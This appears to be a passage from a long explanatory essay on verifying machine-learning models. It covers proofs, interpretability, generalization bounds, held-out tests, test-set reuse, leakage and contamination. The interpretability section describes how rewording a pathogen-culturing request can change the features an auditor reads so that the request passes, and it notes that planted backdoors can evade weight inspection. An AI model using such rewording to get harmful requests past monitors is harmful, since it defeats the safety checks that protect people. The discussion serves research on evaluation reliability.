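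For images, some researchers use a generator network in place of the missing definition. In one benchmark, the generator draws a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier then proves that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. This proof covers the two networks together, but it applies to real roads only if the generator draws them faithfully, which no proof about the weights can establish.

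The chatbot benchmark has a similar weakness. Its designers wanted a classifier to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, however the user phrases it. They generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, but a user may choose a wording that falls outside it. A counterexample may also correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples can't be counted as sentences that fool the classifier.

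### Proofs about datasets

Since the data partly stand in for the specification, it makes sense to try verifying the data. Park, Geißler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a set of logical and arithmetical statements all true. Earlier work had tried the idea on ten invented records. Park and colleagues used two real datasets, one of 1,000 credit applicants and one of 45,211 bank customers, and ran 22 experiments on more than 400 problem files.

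The tests covered four properties. Two require the values in a column to lie within a given range. The third, class balance, requires every label to appear often enough. With 1,000 records, two labels and a tolerance of 2, each label has to appear at least 1,000 / (2 × 2) = 250 times. The fourth, well-distributedness, requires every possible value to be within a set distance of at least one record.

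Solving time depended heavily on how the property was written. For class balance on the 1,000 applicants, the solver took 103.4 seconds with a recursive definition and 0.049 seconds with an equivalent one that spelled out every record. On the bank data, the recursive version timed out from 10,000 records upwards, while the spelled-out version handled 40,000 in under 0.4 seconds. Well-distributedness was the hardest property to check, and its times were erratic, at 0.63 seconds for 500 records, 585.9 for 600 and 250.6 for 700. Rewriting the formula and simplifying the data format allowed the solver to check it on up to 40,000 records, but only for one column at a time.

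So the approach works at a realistic scale on a laptop. But checking these properties may not need a solver, since a short script can count labels or find the largest gap in a sorted column. A solver is easier to justify when a team has many or complicated rules and wants to state them all in one precise language.

The European Union's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be representative, among other things. Park and colleagues say their method can check only the part of such requirements that someone can write as a formula. They use class balance as an example measure of representativeness. But a medical dataset in which half the patients are ill would pass the balance test and still misrepresent a population in which 1% are ill. The solver has only the records, so it cannot check whether they resemble future patients.

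### Checking each output instead

A user who cannot verify a model may still be able to verify its outputs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general scheme. Its example is a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average doesn't settle whether this answer is right.

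In their scheme the model first gives its answer. A checking algorithm then puts a series of questions to the model and accepts or rejects the answer. People write the checking algorithm for one particular task and prove two things about it:

- Completeness: for every input there is some way of responding that gets the correct answer accepted.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, the algorithm accepts with probability at most s, however clever or dishonest the model is.

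Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. In a simple version of such a proof, the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies the numbers 3 and −1. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger than 6, because any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 6. The checker doesn't have to search for the divisor or look at the model's weights.

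If the checker accepts 95% of a model's answers and s is 1%, then at least 94% of the answers are correct. The 95% is an average over a distribution of inputs and may be lower for another user, but s does not depend on the distribution. If the new user's questions are harder, the checker will reject more answers but will still accept a wrong answer at most 1% of the time. A protocol for checking a whole model's risk, by contrast, needs some data.

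The developer can also use such a checker in training, by letting the model attempt problems and adjusting its weights towards the attempts the checker accepts. Amit and colleagues note that a version of this, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since become widely used for large language models.

In theory the scheme covers many tasks, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But nobody can prove that the checker is sound unless the correct answers already have a mathematical definition. Transcribing speech, spotting pedestrians, reading an x-ray, translating a letter and summarising a report have no such definition. A weather forecast has a clear check, but only after the day it predicts. Programming is in between. A compiler and a few tests will reject many bad programs, and a program with a formal specification can be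 fully proved correct against it, but customers mostly describe what they want in ordinary language.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) addresses the case where translating the customer's request into a formal specification is impractical. It trains a weaker, trusted model to question the stronger one about its code, which extends the idea to tasks where writing a checker by hand is infeasible. But the checker learns from labelled examples, so its reliability is itself an average over a distribution. Hammond and Adam-Day would like to limit its worst error on any input, since safety can depend on that, but in training they can only measure the worst error among the examples they have.

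### Reading the weights

The owner of a model can also try to work out how it computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have used this approach to trace a mechanism for base-10 addition in a language model, which a test score could not have revealed.

For large language models, though, much of this work examines a second network instead of the model itself. Individual units in the model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train the second network to imitate part of the model using features that are active only occasionally and that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these labels are. They took such networks for five openly available models, reworded sentences with the aim of preserving their meaning, and compared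 the 20 most active features before and after. In their opening example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features about pathogens. After a synonym swap, the most active features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

In the worst layer of one stand-in for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replacing a single word left about eight or nine of the 20 features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. For a different kind of stand-in for the same model, the figures were about 16 and 11. Some of this instability comes from the model, not the stand-in, since substituting a single synonym also changed the model's own prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff also cite a finding that automatic scores for the labels are about as high when the underlying network has random weights. A convincing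 set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, let alone that it works well.

They then used neural network verification to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates. Retraining one stand-in to lower this bound cut it by about 90%, though only two or three of the top 20 features were provably stable afterwards. The bounds hold for one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a similar scale, using GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. In GPT-2's second layer, its method certified 47.9% of one type of query for very small changes, compared with 0.2% for an older method.

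Inspection is currently better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If it shows that a speech recogniser identifies the word "seven" partly by the hum of one brand of microphone, the developer has good reason to worry. But an inspection that finds nothing wrong may have missed a fault because the stand-in used to inspect the model has no feature for it. Under cryptographic assumptions, a deliberately planted fault can escape detection even by someone with full access to the model's weights.

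Better tools may narrow these gaps, but even a complete account of the weights would describe only how the model turns recordings into transcripts, not the recordings that customers will send.

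## How a held-out test measures a model

Developers hold back a test set because, if used properly, it gives a guarantee about the model's risk. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. For a speech recogniser, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n recordings at random from the distribution D in which the recogniser will work, and have people write the correct transcripts.
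2. Keep these examples away from training and from anyone who makes decisions about the model.
3. Finish the model, then run it once on all n recordings.
4. Average the losses to estimate the risk.

### Why the average is close to the risk

With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, each test example works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R, the model's risk. On average over all possible test sets, the share of errors equals R. A particular test set can still be lucky or unlucky, and in 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on how often it misses by a margin of e or more:

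P(|estimate − R| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

The proof uses the loss Z on one example, which lies between 0 and 1, and any positive number t. The estimate is too high by at least e exactly when exp(t × the sum of Z − R over all n examples) is at least exp(tne).

- By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. So the probability is at most the average of the first exponential divided by exp(tne).
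- The exponential of a sum is a product. Because the examples are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the n separate averages.
- Hoeffding showed that each of these averages is at most exp(t²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − tne).
- This is smallest at t = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, which adds the factor of 2.

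For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives n = ln(40) / 2e².

| Margin | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 740 |
| 3 percentage points | about 2,050 |
| 1 percentage point | about 18,400 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 1.8 million |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives about 15,000 examples for a margin of 1 percentage point. Its calculation covers only estimates that are off in one direction, and covering both directions would take more examples.

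These figures are for the worst case, a model that is wrong about half the time. The measured error rate varies less when errors are rare. If the recogniser's error rate is around 5%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of 1 percentage point with only about 1,800 examples.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains only the number of examples and the margin. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) proves a slightly sharper version of the guarantee for every distribution and every classifier. So 18,400 recordings are enough whether the recogniser is a ten-line program or a network with a trillion weights that nobody understands.

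A test can therefore replace inspection. Verifiers still run out of time on many small transformers, whereas a tester only has to run the model. But the test gives a weaker result, an estimate of an average over D that may be off by more than the margin in up to 5% of tests.

Langford describes the test as a game in which a Learner tries to convince a Verifier. The Learner has to hand over the classifier before the Verifier draws the examples. The Verifier then doesn't need to trust the Learner or know how the classifier was made. Unlike someone checking a factorisation, the Verifier needs fresh labelled examples.

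### Bounds from the training data

Labelled examples are expensive, and a developer who sets some aside for testing cannot train on them. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on those examples as well would cut the error from 50% to zero. The error on the training data cannot replace the test error, because a program that only stores its training recordings makes no errors on them. The coin-toss argument does not apply to the training data because the learning program chose the model for doing well on those examples.

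Learning theory's classical repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every model the program could have chosen. If there are |H| of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most |H| times the chance for a single model. With n training examples and confidence 1 − δ, this gives:

R ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The size of the model now matters a great deal. VGG-16, the photograph classifier from the verification competition, has 138 million weights. At 32 bits each, they can take 2 to the power of 4.4 billion different settings, so a margin of 1 point would require about 15 trillion training examples. With the 1.3 million or so in ImageNet's usual training set, the formula gives an upper limit of over 3,000% on the error rate. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is no better than guessing.

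Better bounds penalise a model for the length of its shortest description, or for how far training moved it from a starting point fixed in advance. According to *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), most bounds are still vacuous for medium-to-large networks or apply only to a modified network. The paper avoids this problem by using a simpler stand-in that has a good guarantee of its own, and measures how often the stand-in and the real network disagree on unlabelled data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the network five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and checks how well the network's internal representation separates the classes in that fifth.

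The last column of this table adds the one-sided Hoeffding margin for 10,000 fresh test images to the same measured error.

| Bound | Data | Measured error | Bound on the error | Bound from 10,000 held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.6% |

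Göring and colleagues know of no earlier bound for an unmodified network on CIFAR-100 that is better than guessing, so the 44.6% bound is progress. But a plain held-out test gives a far tighter bound, and both methods need some data that the network, or a retrained copy of it, has not seen.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The accuracy they could guarantee was 6 to 11 points below the accuracy they measured. To get that close, they used between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks and had to make the changes from fine-tuning almost 15,000 times more compressible than usual, which lowered accuracy somewhat. A held-out test with 2,050 tasks has a margin of error of 3 points and requires no compression.

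Bounds are looser for the earlier stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives a bound that is better than guessing for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) measures loss per token (a word or piece of a word) in nats, a unit of information. In a typical case, the model's measured loss is about 2 nats, the bound adds about 1.8, and guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. The model is therefore provably much better than guessing, but its true loss could be almost double the measured one. The bound also covers only predictions of the next token after passages that occur in the training text.

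Researchers mostly pursue such bounds to explain why large networks do well on new data, because a test can only show that they do.

### Cross-validation

When labelled data are scarce, a single test set may be too small to be useful. Forty examples give a Hoeffding margin of 21 points. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into k equal parts and trains k models, leaving out a different part each time. The developer tests each model on the part left out of its training and averages the k results, so every example serves once for testing. Lecture slides from RPI, an American university, recommend a variant for test sets of a few dozen examples, in which the developer randomly splits the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing, repeats this about ten times, and averages the results.

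People commonly split the data into five or ten parts, mostly by convention. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025) want people to choose the number by reasoning about the problem at hand instead.

Cross-validation is harder to interpret than a single test. It averages the results of k models, each trained on slightly less than the full data, but the developer will probably release another model trained on all of it. The k models also share most of their training data, so their results are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the average. In 2005, Langford knew of only weak general guarantees for some variants of cross-validation.

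### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee from a held-out test holds only if the test examples are drawn independently of one another from the distribution in which the model will work, the labels are correct, and the developer uses the test set once, on a finished model.

A larger test set doesn't help if it comes from the wrong distribution. If the call centre in the earlier example tested model 1 on a million of the dictation company's recordings, it would measure the model's 95.1% accuracy on those recordings very precisely, but the model would still get only 67.8% of the call centre's own recordings right.

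If the test examples are not independent, they give less information than their number suggests. Suppose 10,000 recordings come from 100 speakers, and the recogniser gets either all or none of each speaker's recordings right. The test then has only 100 independent results, and its margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. Langford calls the assumption that examples are drawn independently from D the only unverifiable one in the theory, and gives the example of weather forecasts, where days far enough apart are reasonably close to independent.

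When some labels are wrong, the test measures how often the model disagrees with the labellers. In a yes-or-no task, if 3% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time.

The last condition fails when a developer looks at the score, changes the model and tests again, because the new model then depends on the test examples.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

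ImageNet's doubtful labels, such as the pie labelled "pizza", also affect the many test sets built from it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated the label error rates of several of these sets from images on which two very different models agreed. The rates were 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than in ImageNet. One likely reason is that people often build harder test sets by picking images that models get wrong, and a model's correct answer is counted as wrong when the label is wrong.

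*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from one such set, ImageNet-Hard. Accepting a corrected label as well as the original raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 13.0). The ranking of the models changed less. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.90, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), so roughly one pair of models in 20 changed order.

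Under stricter scoring, which no longer accepted the original label where it was wrong, the best model's accuracy on the images with the most careful corrections rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rise was small because two kinds of mistake in the labels nearly cancelled out. With the corrected labels, 26% of the model's errors became successes, but 13% of its successes became errors because the model had matched old labels for things that were not in the picture.

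Rankings have been less stable in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a popular benchmark for this task, and found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after the correction.

BIRD also has a hidden test set, but keeping it hidden may not reduce the effect of wrong labels. *SALUS* (2026) compared the top 30 systems on the hidden set and the public development set, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.664, which means that about one pair of systems in six changed order. Some systems scored too close together on the development set for their order to be statistically meaningful, yet they kept that order on the hidden set far more often than chance would predict. *SALUS* suggests that both sets contain the same kinds of labelling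 mistakes, and that the same systems gain on both by matching them.

Mistakes also spread when people build new tests from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, unchanged in later benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that removing multiple-choice questions with writing errors moved some of the ten language models it ranked by up to two places. Corrections like these will probably not erase a wide gap between two models, but they may erase a lead of a point or two.

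### Rare failures

Suppose a voice-controlled machine must almost never mishear "stop", and the recogniser passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. So after a perfect test of n trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If customers say "stop" a million times a day, that allows 300 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If a person takes ten seconds to check each recording, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time employee. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials. Proving self-driving cars safe by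 driving them is slow for the same reason.

The usual way of calculating error bars is misleading when a test finds no errors. It estimates the spread from the observed results, which in this case have none, so the error bar has zero width however few trials there were. Langford recommends exact calculations with the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality is still correct, but for rare failures it requires far more trials than necessary. The one-in-a-million claim would need about 1.5 trillion trials without an error.

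A better formula could not reduce the three million trials by much. If a model's true failure rate is one in a million, a test with 100,000 trials will usually show no failures, which is the same result a model that never fails would get. To tell the two models apart with less testing, the tester needs something besides random trials, such as a proof or knowledge of which inputs are likely to cause failures.

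### Error bars for language models

Companies often publish language models' test scores without error bars. The Anthropic paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate them. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. If each question is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions therefore has an interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%.

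Many tests break the independence condition by asking several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which is calculated by taking the ordinary squared standard error, adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group, and then taking the square root. The term is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides.

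Correcting for clusters of related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in a report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow.

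To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. Suppose model A gets 820 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 800. If the tester treats these as separate results, the difference is 2.0 points with a margin of 3.4, so it could easily be chance. But if A got 40 questions right that B got wrong, and B got 20 right that A got wrong, subtracting question by question reduces the margin to 1.5 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. Pairing the scores helps because most of the uncertainty comes from how hard the questions happen to be, and both models answered the same ones.

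Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question removes some of this noise. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so only adding questions can reduce it. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

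None of these methods is new to statisticians. *evalci* (2026), a free software library that applies them to language model tests, describes all its routines as decades old.

The population is imaginary because test makers rarely draw their questions at random from a defined one. They usually write the questions or collect them from exams and websites. An interval of 77.5% to 82.5% therefore describes how the score might vary over other questions produced in the same way, and those may be quite different from the questions users ask.

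## How reuse, leakage and contamination spoil a test set

A held-out test guarantees something about a model's risk only if the test examples are new to the model. A developer can spoil them through adaptive reuse, which means using earlier test results to choose the next model. Leakage can also spoil them, when a mistake in handling the data lets information about the test examples into training. A third problem is contamination, where the training data may contain the test questions themselves. This is hard to rule out when a company trains on much of the web.

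### Choosing models by their test scores

Suppose a competition has a test set with 10,000 yes-or-no labels. The organiser keeps the labels secret but reports the score of every submission. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers, and each scores about 50%, give or take about half a percentage point by luck. The contestant discards every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the remaining 500 or so, question by question. The result scores about 57%. On new questions the same method would score 50%, since the contestant never looked at the questions.

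This attack comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The 500 surviving lists match the secret labels on about 50.4% of the questions, slightly more than chance. On a typical question, about 252 of the 500 lists are right, give or take 11, so their majority vote is right about 57% of the time.

A contestant who just picked the best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 51.6%. All of those lists existed before anyone saw a score, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each of them. The chance that any of k lists has a score more than e away from its true accuracy is therefore at most 2k exp(−2ne²). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000. The margin grows roughly as √(log k / n).

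The vote is different because it depends on the scores. A test with n questions has n + 1 possible scores, so after k − 1 tests there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible histories. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that each history could lead to a different next model. A guarantee has to cover all of these models, and the logarithm of their number is roughly k log n, so the bound grows with k instead of log k. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst-case error as about √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.03 if the models are fixed in advance and 0.3 if they are chosen using earlier scores, which is large enough to make most test scores useless.

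An honest analyst can also spoil a held-out set by reusing it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example has 10,000 measurements that are pure noise and a label decided by a coin flip. As a precaution, the analyst keeps only measurements that correlate with the label in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these measurements scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples.

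### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Using a fresh test set for every question would avoid the problem, but labels cost money. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, instead restricts what the analyst learns from the held-out set.

1. The analyst submits a model.
2. The algorithm calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two are close, for example within 4 points, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. It adds a little random noise to the threshold, so that the analyst cannot tell exactly where it lies.
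4. If they are further apart, the model has overfitted. The algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and takes one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

An analyst whose models don't overfit learns only that the two figures are close. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that changing any one held-out example would barely change the probabilities of the possible answers. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people's records, but it also prevents overfitting, because an analyst who has learned almost nothing about any single example cannot fit a model to it. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size.

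In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. Suppose an analyst wants answers to 1,000 questions, all correct to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and allows for ten overfitted models. The theorem requires about 70 million held-out examples for this. Using a fresh test set for each question would take only about 2.1 million in total. The theorem requires fewer examples than fresh test sets only above roughly 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, so the practical case for Thresholdout depends more on the experiments.

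Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and designed for competitions. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the announced score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the contestant submits. A guarantee therefore has to cover far fewer possible sequences of announced scores. The random-list attack also stops working well, because the contestant can no longer see which lists scored above 50%.

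The Ladder's error is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), or 0.09 in the running example, again ignoring constants. No method can guarantee an error below about (log k / n)^(1/2), or 0.03. Hardt (2017) narrowed the gap in *Climbing a shaky ladder* with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). Contestants can weaken the protection by opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

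Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The Ladder's top ten was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. But Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted in the first place.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet test images for most of a decade, and the theory allowed for a lot of overfitting. To measure it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the originals, and crowd workers marked the ones that showed the named object. They then chose 10,000 images that workers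 had marked about as often as the original ones.

All the models did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

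Chance cannot explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of about 1 point. Adaptive reuse doesn't fit well either. It should have shrunk the lead of later models on the new images, because those models had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and with 1.7 on a rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which their experiment would not detect.

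Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They built another test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, using only the images that workers picked most often, and average accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original set. A seemingly minor choice in assembling the test set therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the worst and best of the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested.

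In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that the matching itself had made the new images harder. They compare it to searching a pile of fair coins for ones that match coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look like a match, but they are still fair. Similarly, only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some confusing images were picked often by luck and went into the new set.

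Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, who picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained. Even if reuse caused all 3.6 points, it did much less damage than the worst case allows.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared the public rankings, which contestants could see throughout, with final rankings from test sets used only once.

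### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers already behave a bit like the Ladder algorithm. Blum and Hardt point out that if researchers act on a test result only when it clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the algorithm.

Mania and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models are very similar. If two models are each right on 75% of images and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the images. Real ImageNet models agreed much more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, and so did models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10. Testing many near-copies of one model reveals little more than testing it once. By taking this similarity into account, Mania and colleagues obtained a guarantee four times better than a carefully optimised standard one.

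A test set with more labels is also harder to overfit through reuse. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a random guess is rarely right and its score reveals little about the correct answers. The best attack that Feldman and colleagues could devise started from a good model, used 5,000 queries and gained only about 3 points. They say attacks this sophisticated are unlikely to happen by accident.

Mania and colleagues think these explanations probably all contribute. But the explanations depend on how people happen to use a test set. A small yes-or-no test offers much less protection, especially against someone trying to exploit it.

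### Rankings and scores

Hardt concludes more broadly from this record that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carry over surprisingly well between datasets, while accuracy figures often fail to carry over even between similar ones. The strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

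This is a good reason to use benchmarks to choose between designs, but it is less useful to someone buying a finished model. Every design in the ImageNot comparison was trained on the new kind of data, but a finished speech recogniser keeps the weights it has. In the earlier example, the recogniser that worked better for the dictation company worked worse for the call centre. A buyer also needs to know whether a model is right 83% or 72% of the time, which a ranking does not show.

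Rankings of language models are also less stable, because they often combine many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. With no other entrants, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Now suppose two weak models join. They take the bottom two places on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's average rank falls to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead, although neither model has changed. According to Hardt, adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top.

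### Leakage

The damage from adaptive reuse usually builds up over many tests, but leakage can ruin a test set before anyone has used it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types of leakage, which the table illustrates with a speech recogniser.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer reports the accuracy on the training recordings. |
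| Processing the data before splitting them | The developer adjusts all recordings using averages that include the test recordings. |
| Selecting inputs with the help of test data | The developer keeps the sound features that best predict the words in all the recordings. |
| Duplicates | The same recording appears in both sets under different file names. |
| Inputs that give away the answer | The model receives the file name, which contains the spoken word. |
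| Training on the future | The developer trains on this year's calls and tests on last year's. |
| Related examples | The same people speak in both sets. |
| A biased test set | The test set contains only clear recordings. |

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews that had found leakage, in a total of 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. Leakage affected all 62 papers in a radiology review, 48 of 71 in a clinical epidemiology review and 53 of 100 in a neuropsychiatry review. The collection includes only fields where someone had looked for errors and found them, so these figures don't measure how common leakage is across science.

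Kapoor and Narayanan then examined one field in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models predicted them much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. All of these claims failed because of leakage. Once they removed the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

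An invented example shows how leakage can favour a complex model. A researcher has a table with one row per country and year, and a war broke out in half of the rows. Economic growth is missing from 30% of the rows. Before splitting the data, the researcher fills each gap with the average for rows with the same outcome, which is 1.3% for war and 3.4% for peace. A flexible model can learn that a growth rate of exactly 1.3% means war, and will get all the filled-in rows right. If it is right on 80% of the others, it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%. Logistic regression gains less, because it can only give growth a larger or smaller weight. The filled-in values don't help either model predict next year's wars, because nobody yet knows which average to fill in.

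A reader of the finished paper might see only that the researcher "filled in missing values". Kapoor and Narayanan say that no one could have found any of the errors by reading the civil war papers. They propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" for each paper, with questions designed to expose every type of leakage. They say the sheet would have made the errors in all these papers detectable.

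### When the test is on the web

Researchers who tested ImageNet models generally knew which images the models had trained on. Companies now train language models on huge collections of web pages, which may include the test questions, the answers and discussions of both. Outsiders usually cannot inspect this data. A test's makers can exclude its questions from their own training data, but they cannot make other developers do the same.

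Contamination can change rankings as well as scores. Suppose model A can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, and model B 65%. If A has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% and rank above B.

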